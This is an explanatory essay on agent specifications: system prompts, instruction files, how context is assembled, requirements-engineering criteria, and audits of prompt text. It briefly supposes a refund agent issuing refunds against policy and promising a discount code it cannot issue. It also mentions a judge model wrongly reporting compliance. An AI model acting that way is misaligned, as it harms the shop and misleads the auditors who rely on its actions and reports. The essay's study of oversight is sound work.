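# Natural-language agent specifications as a basis for verification

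## What agent specifications are and how they reach the model

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The program sends the model a text, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program stops the loop. Coding agents are a common kind. A developer states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into tasks, edits files and runs commands with little human help.

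People configure these agents mostly in prose. When a company wants an agent to handle refunds, an employee usually writes down the agent's job, what it may do and what it must not do, rather than programming the refund rules, and software passes that text to the model. All the text written for this purpose makes up the agent's *agent specification*. This appeals to auditors because a compliance officer can read a page of English rules in a few minutes but cannot read the billions of numbers inside the model. However, a readable page of rules may never have reached the model, or may be too vague to check, and writing more does not obviously fix either problem.

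### The kinds of text

Take an invented online shop that uses an agent to answer customers' messages about returns. The agent has four tools: it can look up an order, open a file in the shop's document folder, ask a human supervisor for approval, and issue a refund. Its instructions begin "You are the refund assistant of an online shop" and go on with four rules:

- Refund only orders delivered within the last 30 days.
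- Get a supervisor's approval before issuing any refund above €200.
- Treat customers fairly, and make exceptions where they are reasonable.
- Follow the refund policy in `refund-policy.md`.

The policy file runs to several pages and contains, among much else, a ban on refunds for clearance items.

The opening line and the four rules form the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which the software gives the model before any user message. In *AISPA*, a study of system prompts in commercial products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. It persists across conversations, unlike the user prompt, which a person types at the time. End users normally cannot see the system prompt, and companies rarely disclose it. Lin and colleagues grant that there are legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as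 protection against attacks, but it may leave an outside auditor without the most basic document.

The sentence about the refund assistant is a *role prompt*, the part of a specification that states who the agent is and what its job is. A role prompt that describes a character, with a name and a temperament, is a *persona*. Role prompts leave much to inference. For example, readers will disagree about whether the refund assistant has authority to offer a discount code instead of a refund, because the shop's opening line doesn't specify this.

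Coding agents also use an *instruction file*, a text file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the agent loads as standing guidance for a project. It typically covers the project's architecture, build and test commands, coding conventions, and rules for using tools. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 public code repositories and found no common template. One file has 21 lines in 3 sections, and another has 329 lines in 74 sections.

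A *linked file* is another document that a prompt or instruction file refers to and that the agent may or may not load, such as the shop's refund policy. A *tool description* is text given to the model that describes what a tool does and what inputs it takes. It can also contain rules. If the refund tool's description includes "use only after looking up the order", that rule is part of the specification, even though it is outside the system prompt and the tool's supplier may have written it.

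A *model specification* is a developer's published document on how its models should behave in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. It covers every product built on the model and does not include rules specific to one product, such as the shop's 30-day rule.

### How the text becomes the model's input

The model has no standing access to any of these documents. On each turn, the surrounding program gives it one long sequence of text, called its context, and a shop rule left out of that context cannot guide the answer. Even the system prompt is seldom fixed. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) explains that software usually assembles it from components, many of which are included only under certain conditions. That account draws on leaked source code for Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. The code had become public by accident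 shortly before. For other large commercial products, outsiders can at best extract a finished prompt, without seeing how the software assembled it.

The wording of a rule can depend on how a customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code, the instructions about the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs commands, were worded differently for customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud until 18 September 2026. An auditor who had obtained one customer's prompt could not have assumed that another customer's was the same.

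Claude Code is a convenient example because its documentation covers the assembly in detail. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* takes the reader through a sample session, with representative sizes in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text):

1. The system prompt comes first, at about 4,200 tokens. The user never sees it.
2. The software adds notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, details of the computer it is running on, the names of external tools, and one-line descriptions of "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. The full tool descriptions and skill texts stay out until the agent needs them.
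3. Instruction files follow: the user's personal `CLAUDE.md` with 320 tokens, then the project's with 1,800.
4. Only now comes the user's request, a single sentence of 45 tokens.
5. As the agent works, each file it opens and each tool result joins the sequence. Some rules arrive only at this stage, because their author has tied them to particular files. The user sees a one-line notice with the name of the rule file, without its content.

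In this sample, about 7,850 tokens precede a 45-token request. Part of that text is saved notes that the model itself wrote in previous sessions. The agent can also hand part of the job to a subagent, a second instance of the model with a separate context. The subagent receives its own, shorter system prompt and a task that the first instance wrote. Most subagents also get a copy of `CLAUDE.md`, but two of the built-in ones don't. According to Anthropic's changelog, developers have also been able to leave a project's instruction files out for custom subagents since 14 September 2026. Different parts of one job may therefore run under different rules.

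Which instruction files load also depends on the software version. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether agents follow such files, using Claude Code versions 2.1.92 and 2.1.123. Those versions read the `CLAUDE.md` in the project's root folder at the start of a session. They did not read `AGENTS.md` by default, so McMillan's script put an import line, `@AGENTS.md`, at the top of `CLAUDE.md`. Files in subfolders loaded when the agent worked in those folders. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still stated that Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and not `AGENTS.md`.

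That changed on 18 September 2026. According to the documentation current in late November, Claude Code now reads `AGENTS.md` directly, but by default only if neither the working folder nor any folder above it contains a `CLAUDE.md`. A private `CLAUDE.local.md` has the same effect. Suppose a team relies on `AGENTS.md` and one developer adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` for her own notes, keeping it out of the shared repository as Anthropic recommends. Under the default settings, the team's rules stop loading for her alone. Someone auditing the shared repository will find `AGENTS.md` in place and nothing to show why her copy of Claude Code ignores it.

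Several smaller mechanisms, all from the same documentation by Anthropic, separate the file on disk from the text that the model receives:

- An import with the `@` sign pulls a file in automatically, up to four links deep. A sentence that merely asks the agent to read a file does not, and the content enters the context only if the model decides to open it.
- The software strips comments in HTML format from `CLAUDE.md` before loading it.
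- Files that load during the work have a size limit, 40,000 characters for a model with a context of 200,000 tokens. Beyond it the model receives only the beginning, with a note that it should read the rest.
- If two files contradict each other, the software does not resolve the conflict. It joins the files together, and the model may follow either.

Loaded instructions do not always stay loaded, either. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary (a step called compaction). It then rereads the root `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but Anthropic warns that files from subfolders and rules tied to particular files are lost in the summary. They return only when the agent next accesses a matching file. A rule can therefore stop being in force partway through a session even though no one has edited it.

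A linked file governs a run of the refund agent only if it was loaded. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a €60 clearance lamp that arrived last week. In one run, the agent opens `refund-policy.md`, which bans clearance refunds, and refunds the lamp anyway. In another, it refunds the lamp without opening the file. Both refunds are contrary to policy and leave the shop €60 short, but they are different evidence about the agent. In the first run, the model received the ban and did not follow it. In the second, it breached the system prompt's instruction to follow the policy, but it never saw the ban. That run is therefore no evidence of how the model treats the ban, and sharpening the ban's wording would not fix the failure.

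An auditor can tell these cases apart only if somebody kept the right records. Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files loaded at launch. Anthropic also offers a "hook", a script that the software runs at a fixed point, to log which files load, when and why. Another hook runs when settings or skill files change during a session. McMillan stored a cryptographic hash of every configuration file with every run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file changes, so it identifies the exact version on disk. Proving that this version reached the model also requires the loading log.

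### Guidance, enforcement and verification

A model may not follow a rule even when the rule has reached it. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. For actions that must never happen, it recommends *enforcement*, in which software outside the model allows or blocks an action regardless of what the model decides. In one example from Anthropic, a script inspects each command before it runs, and Claude Code blocks the command if the script finds that it would delete files. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended that organisations put bans on particular tools, commands and file paths in the enforced settings, and put reminders about data handling and compliance in `CLAUDE.md` as guidance.

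*Compliance* is agreement between what an agent did and what an applicable rule requires. Either compliance or enforcement can exist without the other. If the shop's payment system rejects every refund above €200 that lacks an approval code, no such refund goes out, although the agent may have tried ten times to issue one. If the payment system has no such check, the agent may still ask for approval every time for a year, but the system would not have blocked a refund issued without it.

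*Testing* means running the agent on chosen cases and examining the results. A hundred trial conversations about expensive returns give some reason to expect the same behavior in similar conversations, but the next customer may write something no tester thought of. *Verification* means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. In the strict sense, this is a proof that covers every run the system could produce. People also use the word more loosely for checking a finished run against a rule, which gives a much weaker result but is often the only option available.

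### Four questions

Someone who wants to rely on the shop's €200 rule, in either sense of verification, has four things to find out.

1. Is this the text in force? The document folder may hold three drafts of the system prompt, and only the record of what the software sent to the model can show which one applied in a given conversation.

2. Is the rule checkable? A *checkable rule* is one for which a stated procedure, applied to available records, decides whether the agent followed it. The €200 rule comes close: take every refund above that amount and look for an earlier approval. Even so, somebody has to decide whether two refunds of €150 on one order count as one. The rule about fairness is much worse off, because two supervisors can read the same conversation and disagree.

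3. Did the agent follow it? To answer this, a person or a program has to go through the *traces*, the records of single runs with their messages, tool calls and tool results. Nothing in an instruction file does this by itself. McMillan points out that such files come with no built-in confirmation that the agent has followed their rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

4. Would the records show a violation? If supervisors sometimes approve refunds by telephone and nobody logs the calls, an approved refund and an unapproved one look identical in the trace. An auditor who finds no violations in such records has learned very little.

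Adding detail to the specification can improve one of the four answers while making another worse. A sentence saying that several refunds on one order count as a single refund makes the €200 rule easier to check. But if the shop puts it on the ninth page of `refund-policy.md`, the sentence is less certain to be in force when the customer writes.

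## What makes a written rule checkable

Software engineers were dealing with uncheckable prose long before language models. When a supplier finishes a program, the supplier and the customer have to agree on whether it is what the customer ordered. They compare it with a requirements specification, a document that lists what the software must do. If the document requires only that the program "works well", it gives them nothing specific to check.

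### The engineering criterion

The usual definition comes from IEEE recommended practice 830 (IEEE, 1998), under which a requirement is verifiable if there is "some finite cost-effective process with which a person or machine can check" that the product meets it. The online shop could check whether customers are honest by sending an inspector to everyone who reports a broken lamp, but no shop will do that over €60. A refund rule that depends on the customer's honesty is therefore uncheckable in practice, because the check is not cost-effective.

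IEEE gives "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen" as examples of requirements that can't be checked, because nobody can define "well", "good" or "usually". Its example of a checkable requirement is that a program must produce its output within 20 seconds of a given event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds every time. If nobody can find a way to check a requirement, IEEE advises removing or revising it.

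IEEE also classes "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as unverifiable because no testing can establish it, though a mathematical proof can for some programs. Testing can't establish that the shop's €200 rule will hold in every future conversation either. Calling the rule checkable means only that someone can decide whether a finished conversation followed it.

Verifiability depends on other qualities of the text. A specification is *unambiguous* if every requirement in it has only one interpretation, and IEEE regards ambiguous requirements as generally unverifiable. INCOSE, the professional council for systems engineers, adds that "all intended audiences" must share that interpretation. For the refund agent, these would include the shop's lawyer, the supervisor on duty and the model. A specification is *complete* if it contains every significant requirement and defines a response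 to every class of input in every class of situation that can arise. It is *consistent* if none of its requirements conflict.

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 replaced IEEE 830 in 2011. Its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), passed its latest review in April 2025. Its term "requirements verification" can mislead an auditor, because it means checking whether the requirements are well formed. A shop could complete that check on its refund prompt without ever running the agent.

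On how to make a requirement verifiable, the standard has little to offer beyond the remark that measurability helps, as *UOOR* (2025), a proposal for a stricter method, points out. It does recommend a sentence pattern, which *ReqBrain* (2025) gives as condition, subject, action, object and constraint. The €200 rule fits the pattern:

- Condition: when a refund would bring the total refunded on one order above €200,
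- Subject and action: the agent shall obtain
- Object: a supervisor's approval
- Constraint: through the approval tool, before it issues the refund.

Whoever fills in the slots has to settle questions that the original wording left open. Two refunds of €150 on one order are now added together, and an approval by telephone is not valid.

### One job, three specifications

An agent's requirements have to cover more than its task. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists the service the agent should provide, the authority its owner delegates to it, and the conditions for accepting its behaviour. A prompt may describe the service clearly but leave the authority undefined. Three invented prompts for the refund agent differ mainly in how clearly they define its authority.

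The vague prompt has 13 words:

> You are the refund assistant of an online shop. Be helpful and careful.

The persona has 57:

> You are Marta, a senior refund specialist with twenty years' experience in online retail. Colleagues bring you the cases nobody else can settle. You are warm and patient, you spot a fraudulent claim at a glance, and you know when to bend a rule. You treat the company's money like your own.

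The operational role has 53, plus a linked file:

> You handle refund requests for an online shop. Issue a refund only if the order record shows delivery within the last 30 days. If a refund would bring the total refunded for one order above €200, first get a supervisor's approval through the approval tool. Before issuing any refund, open `refund-policy.md` and follow it.

The policy file still bans refunds for clearance items. In every case below, the agent has looked up the order and opened the policy file if there is one. "Undecided" means two careful readers could defend opposite answers from the text.

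| Action | Vague prompt | Persona | Operational role with linked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund €60 for a kettle delivered 12 days ago | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund €260 for headphones delivered 10 days ago, without asking a supervisor | Undecided | Undecided | Forbidden |
| Refund €40 for a jacket delivered 34 days ago to a customer who was in hospital | Undecided | Undecided | Forbidden |
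| Refund €60 for a clearance lamp delivered last week | Undecided | Undecided | Forbidden, by the linked file |
| Offer a 10% discount code instead of a refund | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The persona is more than four times as long as the vague prompt but settles the same cases. Both allow the kettle refund only because a refund assistant or specialist's job is to pay ordinary refunds. The operational role is slightly shorter than the persona and settles three more cases.

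The persona can also be used to argue either side. For the headphones, a specialist with twenty years of experience, to whom colleagues bring their hardest cases, presumably doesn't need anyone's approval for €260, but someone who treats the company's money as her own might well want a second opinion. The persona doesn't settle the jacket case either, since Marta knows when to make an exception to a rule, but the prompt contains no relevant rule.

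Most of these sentences are descriptions. *ReqSeek* (2026), a project to collect requirements automatically, gives the example "The backend uses PostgreSQL", which is good English but not a requirement under the standard because it imposes no verifiable obligation. "You are a senior specialist" has the same problem, since a trace contains nothing against which to check a claim such as twenty years' experience.

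A rule phrased as a description can still be checkable. A short program could check "Marta never issues a refund before she has looked up the order" against every trace. A job description can also imply requirements. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a developer "who writes clean and simple code", which amounts to a demand on the quality of the output, but the reader still has to decide how simple the code must be. A persona can therefore contain checkable rules, but only if its author writes them in, and more biography does not add any. Whether it makes the agent behave better is a separate question for experiments.

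### Silence

The discount code is undecided in all three columns because no version mentions discounts. Some readers will think the offer is allowed because nobody has forbidden it. Others will say an employee may give away the shop's money only if the shop has authorised it.

In IEEE's terms, a specification that doesn't define a response for some case is incomplete, and the remedy is to add the missing response. This is practical for a form with six fields, but a customer who can type anything will eventually raise something the specification doesn't cover.

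A default clause covers such cases without anyone having to foresee them. If the prompt ends with "Do nothing that these instructions do not list", the discount code is forbidden, but so is telling a customer where her parcel is. With "Anything not forbidden is allowed", the agent may tell her, but it may also promise a free replacement. A better clause sorts actions by their consequences: "Offer customers nothing of monetary value except a refund under these rules. In other matters, use your judgement." A reviewer can check the first sentence by searching the agent's messages for offers. The second leaves much unchecked, but mostly where mistakes do little harm.

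A rule can also send unforeseen cases to a person. IEEE accepts that a specification must sometimes include "to be determined", but requires the author to state why the answer is missing, who will supply it and by when. "If a request falls outside these rules, ask a supervisor" works similarly while the agent is running, but the model still has to detect that the request falls outside the rules.

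The agent's tools also limit the harm it can do where the specification has no rule. The refund agent has no tool that creates discount codes, so it cannot issue a working one. It can still promise a customer a code, and the customer may expect the shop to honour that promise.

The agent still acts when a rule leaves a case undecided. The model will offer the code or not, depending on its training and the rest of the conversation. The trace will record what it did, but an auditor can't mark the result as either a violation or a pass.

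### Conflicts between files

IEEE describes three likely kinds of conflict, and all of them can arise once a prompt refers to other files.

- *Two files give the same thing different properties.* The system prompt limits refunds to 30 days after delivery, and a policy file promises buyers of electronics a refund within 60.
- *Two required actions cannot both happen, or not in the required order.* The prompt demands approval before any refund above €200. A file on damaged goods demands an immediate refund and a report to the supervisor afterwards.
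- *Two files use different words for one thing.* One has "refund" and the other "credit", and nobody can tell whether the €200 limit covers store credit.

Some rules only appear to conflict. The prompt's 30-day rule has the form "only if", so it sets a condition for refunds without guaranteeing one to every customer who meets it. A ban on clearance refunds adds a second condition, and an agent that refuses to refund the lamp obeys both. The policy file's promise to electronics buyers does conflict with the prompt. On day 45, the agent breaches the prompt if it gives a refund and the policy file if it refuses, so an auditor's verdict will depend on which document she uses.

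One sentence can settle a conflict between files, for instance "If the files disagree, the system prompt prevails". Without it, the model may have to choose which file to follow, as it does in Claude Code. Under an IEEE rule for documents of different rank, a specification that disagrees with a higher-level one is incorrect. That rule works only if somebody has ranked the documents. The shop's engineer wrote the prompt and its lawyer wrote the policy, and they may never have discussed whose text takes precedence.

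Repetition is a common source of such conflicts. IEEE warns that when a requirement appears in two places, someone may update only one of them. This favours keeping the clearance ban only in the policy file and linking to it, but the agent might not read the linked file. The operational role therefore requires the agent to open the file before every refund. This requirement is easy to check because opening a file is a tool call, which is recorded in the trace.

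### Open texture

A rule that anyone could check in isolation can become uncheckable when another rule is added, even if its own wording stays the same. The shop's original system prompt, for example, contained a rule that the operational role omits: "Treat customers fairly, and make exceptions where they are reasonable." Restoring it moves the hospital patient's jacket from "forbidden" to "undecided", since many people would call that exception reasonable. The headphones may also become undecided if no supervisor was on duty that evening, and so may the lamp if it arrived broken.

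The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the underlying difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. General terms like "vehicle" have clear cases and uncertain ones, a feature Hart called *open texture*. He did not regard it as bad drafting, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. Until the toy car turns up, they have not decided whether quiet in the park matters more to them than children's pleasure.

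Hart also saw a use for very open standards, such as a duty to take "due care". They suit areas where cases vary too much for the legislature to settle in advance, and they leave the judgment to whoever has the facts. The word "reasonable" in the shop's prompt similarly leaves the decision to the model.

A legal system has courts, though, and a ruling on the toy car can guide the next case. A refund agent has no past rulings to follow unless the shop records them and loads them, so its verdict on the hospital patient may change from one day to the next. There is some evidence of such variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task in two benchmarks five times under identical conditions. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs. The study measured task success rather than how agents interpret open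 terms, but an agent that is inconsistent on tasks with a right answer is unlikely to be more consistent on tasks without one.

Words that look precise also have borderline cases. If the courier left the jacket with a neighbour, who brought it round a week later, it is hard to say on which day the shop delivered it. The operational rule avoids this question by using the date in the order record. This makes the rule checkable, but if the courier entered the wrong date, an agent can follow the rule perfectly and still refuse a customer who was in time.

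The fairness rule can be narrowed similarly. "You may make an exception up to €50 if you state your reason in the order notes" leaves the judgement to the model but sets a checkable limit. A supervisor can review the stated reason, although it may not be what actually produced the decision.

### The prompt as standard and cause

Everything so far would also apply to a rulebook for human clerks or a requirements document for an ordinary program. But editing a prompt changes both the standard by which an auditor judges the agent and the input that produces the agent's behaviour. The shop does this when it replaces "be careful with large refunds" with the €200 rule. By contrast, if a supplier changes "fast" to "within 20 seconds" in a requirements document, the program runs exactly as before until a programmer edits the code.

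IEEE 830 assumed that requirements could be separated from design and instructed writers to leave design out. Prompts rarely keep the two apart. In *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) examined 359 opening prompts from developers' conversations with a chatbot. They sorted the contents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reviewed the result by hand. Of the 290 prompts that concerned coding, 247 combined a requirement with both general and specific guidance on how to meet it, and only two stated a requirement alone. These were one-off requests for code, so the proportions may not hold for system prompts, but the operational role contains the same mixture. Its ban on clearance refunds is a requirement, while its order to open the policy file first is a method of meeting that requirement, and breaking the order alone does the shop no harm.

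Test results therefore apply only to the wording that was tested. If the shop tests the agent under the vague prompt and then makes the text more precise for the auditor, it has to test again. Rabanser and colleagues gave their 15 models five paraphrases of each task, and the models differed widely in how much the rewording affected them. A more explicit version can even lower compliance. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) wrote one small tutoring procedure at four levels of explicitness, and ChatGPT-5's score for following it fell from 0.90 at the third level to 0.39 at the fourth.

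IEEE's advice to remove unverifiable requirements also becomes risky when the specification is the agent's prompt. "Be patient with upset customers" serves no purpose in a requirements document because it can't be verified, but in a prompt it may keep the agent from arguing with people. Deleting every such sentence would leave only rules that can be checked, but it might also make the agent ruder.

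If an audit finds that the agent ignores the 30-day refund limit in one case out of ten, the shop may be tempted to rewrite the rule as "normally refund only within 30 days" instead of trying to change the agent's behaviour. The next report would then show no violations, even if the agent behaved exactly as before. An auditor therefore needs old versions of the prompt as well as the current one, and a record of why each change was made.

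The shop could avoid the double role by keeping two texts, a prompt with whatever wording works best and a separate list of rules that only the auditor uses. Ordinary requirements engineering works roughly like this. But the two texts can stop matching, and the agent may then fail an audit over a rule it never received.

### Whether to use prose at all

One reason to write rules in prose is that more people can read them. IEEE says that software for special requirements languages detects many errors automatically, but that the languages take time to learn, many non-technical users cannot understand them, and they express some kinds of requirement better than others. It advises even authors who use formal notations to keep the natural-language descriptions, so that customers can still follow the document. In the shop, prose lets the lawyer and the supervisor object to a bad rule before it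 does any harm.

People who can read a rule may still disagree about what it means. IEEE calls natural language inherently ambiguous and recommends a review by an independent party. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service with refunds and bookings, originally had 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of them because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. It is unclear from the total how many of the 24 had faulty wording, but some were ambiguous even though they were written specifically to score agents.

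The other argument for prose is that it can handle open-ended work. The fairness rule applies to the customer in hospital, whose case no list of conditions anticipated. But although the rule gives the model some guidance when she writes, an auditor can't use it to decide whether the result is fair. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* gives a small example from programming. An agent told to write "concise" summaries of code still needs to know who will read them, and nobody can assess the summaries until someone specifies the audience. Adding the audience to the instruction makes it more checkable and keeps it in ordinary English.

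One objection to writing rules in prose is that English has no formal semantics. A formal language, such as temporal logic, has mathematical rules that fix exactly which runs satisfy a formula. The model interprets a prompt as it works, and Jin describes the model as parser, interpreter and runtime at once. If the same model later judges whether the agent complied, it may repeat its own misreading and wrongly report compliance.

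A rule like the €200 limit can be checked even though it is written in plain English without formal semantics. Once the rule defines how to count refunds and where approvals must appear, two clerks with the same records will classify nearly every refund the same way. An English rule can therefore meet IEEE's criterion, which requires a cost-effective procedure for checking. Even a formula can fail that criterion if it refers to facts that nobody records.

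Formal languages also do not remove the need for interpretation, because someone has to translate the English. Language models still do this badly. On one benchmark covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Even a perfect translator could not settle every case under the fairness rule. A formula that permits a late refund whenever the variable `reasonable_exception` is true has an exact meaning, but someone would still have to decide whether to set the variable to true for the customer who was in hospital.

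## Audits of prompt text and disputes over its meaning

Anyone who has an agent's written instructions can audit them without running the agent. These audits require few resources, and researchers have done them for commercial system prompts, instruction files and one model specification. The results describe the documents, and people disagree about how much confidence in the agent they justify. This disagreement matters in practice because the US government has begun to ask AI vendors about their system prompts in its contracts.

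### Instructions for and against the user

AISPA (Lin et al., July 2026) examines the system prompts of 88 commercial products to find out whether the prompts protect users or work against them. The set covers 37 general-purpose chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 9 autonomous agents, 5 search and research tools, and 12 specialised applications. Successive versions of a product count separately, so the 37 chatbots represent only 13 product lines, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

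The coders divided each prompt into spans, usually single sentences that each give one instruction. They assigned a span to one or more of eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user agency, handling of unsafe requests, harm prevention, and fairness. They marked the span as protective or problematic on each of its dimensions. "NEVER lie or make things up" counts as protective under truthfulness. An instruction to assume that a command succeeded when the expected output is missing counts as problematic under safe use of tools. The coders did not count instructions that define what the product does unless they include an ethical condition.

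Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, first selected and labeled spans, and was instructed to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then divided the prompts among themselves, rejected labels that the text didn't support, and added spans the model had missed. Finally, three experts met to settle the labels, keeping a "problematic" label only if all three agreed.

The results by product were as follows:

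- 87 of the 88 prompts (98.9%) contain at least one protective instruction.
- 21 (23.9%) contain protective instructions on all eight dimensions, and 14 of these belong to general-purpose chatbots.
- 34 (38.6%) contain at least one problematic instruction.

Lin and colleagues report 3,249 instructions in their abstract, but their final dataset has 1,818 spans, and they don't explain the difference. A span can be labeled under several dimensions, so the spans have 2,420 labels in total, of which 2,346 are protective and 74 problematic.

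The evidence on coder agreement is weak. Before starting, the six annotators all labelled the same 20 spans, and their pairwise agreement was 0.933. But only 3% of the final labels are problematic, and at that rate a random sample of 20 has about an even chance of containing none. The test therefore gives little reason to think that coders would agree on what is problematic, which is the contentious part. The experts' unanimity doesn't establish this either, because they reached it in a joint discussion, where one person can persuade the others.

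More products have a problematic instruction on user agency (18.2%) than on any other dimension. Many of these instructions tell a coding assistant or autonomous agent to carry out its plan without first asking the user, which a programmer who chose an autonomous tool may want. The experts also set aside 29 spans that they could not place on either side, such as an order never to suggest ending the conversation.

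Prompts grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in late 2025, and the average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The number per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3, so the increase may reflect longer prompts more than greater concern for users. Prompt length may also affect the ranking of companies, which Anthropic leads with 62.3 protective instructions per product. An Anthropic model made the first selection of these instructions, and human reviewers may not have caught those it missed, because they are better at deleting a wrong label than at noticing a missing one. There is no sign, however, that the model favoured its maker.

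Lin and colleagues took their 88 prompts from six public GitHub collections of leaked or publicly disclosed prompts. The collections' maintainers said they extract each prompt several times in separate chats to make sure the model isn't inventing it. As a further check, Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in the other five collections. They found one for 50 prompts and measured the overlap between the two copies as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts. The overlap exceeded 70% for only 22 of the 50, and 8 were practically identical.

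A genuine prompt can score low when collections include different amounts of it. One collection has the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt at 102,000 characters, and another has it at 237,000 because it includes the full tool descriptions. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or 60%. A high score can also result from one collector copying another, so it doesn't prove authenticity.

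AISPA measures what the prompts say, not how the products behave, because nobody ran the products. Lin and colleagues remark that the most widely addressed dimensions are also among those "most frequently violated", but these violations are other sentences in the prompts. A product's score would be the same if it ignored half of its protective instructions or all of its problematic ones.

An instruction can also count as protective without being checkable. In the refund agent's prompt, "Treat customers fairly" would count as protective under fairness, even though an auditor can't check it. The 30-day limit, which she can check, would probably be excluded as part of the product's basic function, so the shop would get no credit for it.

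### What programmers put in instruction files

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled a random sample of 332 of their 2,303 instruction files by hand, using 16 categories of content. Test procedures appear in 75.9% of the files, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, and the architecture of the system in 68.1%. Only 14.8% mention security and 14.5% performance. Instructions on the agent's role and behaviour or on working with other AI tools appear in 24.1%. Two inspectors agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third settled the rest.

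A later study, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), found security mentioned more often. It analysed 3,387 files in four formats. Security appears in 29.9% of them when each format counts equally, and in 36.3% of the `AGENTS.md` files. This doesn't establish that programmers have become more careful, because the study sampled different projects and its security category explicitly includes secrets, such as passwords.

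On either count, most instruction files contain nothing about security. If an agent then writes code that stores customers' passwords in a readable log, a reviewer can call it bad work but can't cite a rule that the agent broke. She can't infer much from the omission about how secure the project is, because the rules may be in the tool's system prompt, or other software may scan the code before release. Programmers do often write other rules. Lists of dos and don'ts were the most common category in the later study, with an average of 81.2%.

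Shanto and colleagues also compared files within the same project. Among the more popular projects that had instruction files, 42.2% kept them in more than one format, usually because different coding tools read different files. From these projects they drew 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, and in 62 pairs (16.1%) an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, Dawarich, a location-history application, tells agents in `AGENTS.md` to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, but its `CLAUDE.md` requires Biome.

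An agent could obey both sections in each of the 62 pairs, so none was strictly contradictory. In half of the pairs, the two sections applied to different folders or components, where different instructions may be right. In a project like Dawarich, though, two agents can each comply with their own file and still format the same code differently. An auditor can't judge either agent without knowing which file its software loaded.

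### When judges disagree

Text audits can also check for rules that can't all be followed at once. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale for the principles in model specifications. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Three language models then wrote user requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user already favors one. In one request, a user wants a short paragraph, without any caveats, assuring the board that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

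The analysis covers over 300,000 such requests. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the twelve.

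Models from different companies can be expected to differ, since each company trains its models to its own principles. A test of five OpenAI models was more revealing because all five are supposed to follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the complete Model Spec, a request and one model's answer. They classified the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues treated both non-compliant and ambiguous verdicts as problematic.

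The judges found, by majority vote, that all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where the models' answers differed most and 0.7% of those where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases themselves and found conflicting principles. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. If a researcher asks about something risky, refusing may violate the first principle and answering may violate the second.

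The judges often disagreed. On a set of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%, and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. The judges flagged 40% of the answers on average, and two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The three pairs of judges agreed 72.2% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. Random verdicts would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1.

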